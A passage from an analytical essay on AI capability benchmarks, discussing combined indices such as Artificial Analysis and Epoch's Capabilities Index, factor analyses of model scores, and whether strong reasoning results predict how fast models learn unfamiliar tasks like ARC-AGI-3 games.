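The firm has revised the index since then, so scores from different months aren't always comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model a score of 61 in September. In November the firm gave GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57 and called it level with GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's score had apparently fallen by about four points even though the model hadn't changed.

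Artificial Analysis measures efficiency in money, time and tokens. According to its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model leads the index with 65 points, and each task takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54. Like ARC's cost per puzzle, these figures reflect how much computation a model uses, not how much practice it needs to learn a task.

Epoch AI fits its Capabilities Index to scores from dozens of benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to computer use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Epoch staff and others, sets out the method. It assigns one capability value to each model and a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark, so that:

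expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

Here *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. This method can compare models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

The drawback is that every ability has to fit on one scale. If Epoch added a good test of learning, a model that reasoned very well but learned slowly would still have a single value of *c*. Its poor result would lower that value slightly and otherwise appear as an error in the fit. OpenAI has its own version of the index, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the contents of a review of the GPT-6.2 system card.

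A combined score can also stay nearly flat when a new model improves greatly on individual benchmarks. OpenAI's launch table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-6 Astra 61.2. Between the same two models, the score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar games, rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness. The index's failure to reflect large gains was not limited to learning, since the score on Terminal-Bench Science also rose from 22.4% to 64.6%.

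### Factor analyses of model scores

These differences in coverage would not matter much if reasoning scores predicted learning. Researchers have used factor analysis to look for the structure behind model scores.

In 2023 Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's framework, published *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* with three colleagues. They analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, the basic skill of predicting text. Together these explained about four-fifths of the variation in scores.

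David Ilić reported in 2023 that a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 1,232 models on a public leaderboard. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests, chosen to match four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. They found a strong general factor and a narrower factor combining knowledge with reading and writing. Larger models tended to score higher on both, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise the models had already acquired.

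*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also from 2024, applied a closely related method, principal component analysis, to about 100 public models. One component explained about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and three explained about 97%. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a similar analysis of newer benchmarks in 2025. After general capability, the next pattern mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others, because they were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. That looks more like a result of Anthropic's training priorities than a basic division between mental abilities.

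We can't tell from these analyses whether learning is a separate ability in language models, because they didn't include tests designed to measure it. If no exam requires a model to learn a new procedure, two models could get the same marks on every exam even though one needs 5 examples to learn a procedure and the other needs 500. If a factor explains 85% of the variation in scores, that figure applies only to the exams included in the analysis.

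Adding one learning test wouldn't solve the problem, because a single test can't define a factor. If the test correlated at 0.5 with the general factor, that factor would explain 25% of the variation in its scores. The other 75% would be treated as specific to the test, with no way to tell how much of it was a real ability to learn and how much was noise. As a rule of thumb, researchers need at least three tests per factor. The learning tests should differ as much as possible, perhaps using an unfamiliar game, an invented language and a sequence of office tasks.

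They would also need scores from many models on every benchmark. CL-bench tested ten models and Continual AutoResearch tested five agents, and the two sets only partly overlap. The older analyses had hundreds of models because exam questions are cheap to run. Even those samples were less informative than their size suggests, since many entries on public leaderboards are adapted from the same few base models and inherit their strengths.

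### Does strong reasoning imply fast learning?

Better reasoning should arguably make learning more efficient, since good reasoners get more from each observation. A model that can find a hidden rule in three ARC demonstrations has the main skill needed to work out the controls of a new game. If so, the hundreds of existing reasoning benchmarks test learning indirectly, and separate learning benchmarks add little.

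GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to be a counterexample. It solved 83% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The table compares it with two other models. The figures are OpenAI's, except for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which is ARC Prize's result with the standard harness.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
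| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 90.4% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |

Sol equalled or beat Opus 5 on all four reasoning tests, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much on the unfamiliar games. Ranking the two models by their reasoning scores would therefore have given the wrong order for the games.

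The rival explanation is that Sol could learn but its harness kept discarding its reasoning. This is at least partly right, because Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI restored its memory. The harness could also explain why Opus 5 did better if Opus 5 writes more of its reasoning in its visible replies, but nobody has shown that it does.

But the harness can't be the whole explanation, because Astra did far better than Sol with the same one. It would help to have a score for Sol with the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games. If that score were close to Astra's 99.9%, there would be little reason left to think Sol was a strong reasoner that couldn't learn.

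Astra's results are another reason to be careful with such cases. It helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, when the best previous bound was 240. It also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, and part of that bound hadn't changed for more than 80 years. If ARC Prize had tested it on ARC-AGI-3 only at low effort with the standard harness, where it scored 17.5%, it would have looked like another system that is excellent at mathematics but can't learn a simple game.

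The newest models do well on both kinds of test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and Fable has the highest standard-harness score on ARC-AGI-3 among the leading models. Better reasoning may have made these models better learners, or developers may have improved reasoning and learning separately, or trained the models on many games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Results from three or four strong models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, particularly when their reasoning scores are nearly identical. The five models with ARC-AGI-2 results in OpenAI's table all scored between 89% and 95%, which leaves very little variation for predicting other results.

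The results for retention are much clearer. On the Center for AI Safety's scale, GPT-5 earned most of the points for reasoning and none for storing new memories, so its reasoning score did not predict what it would remember in the next session.
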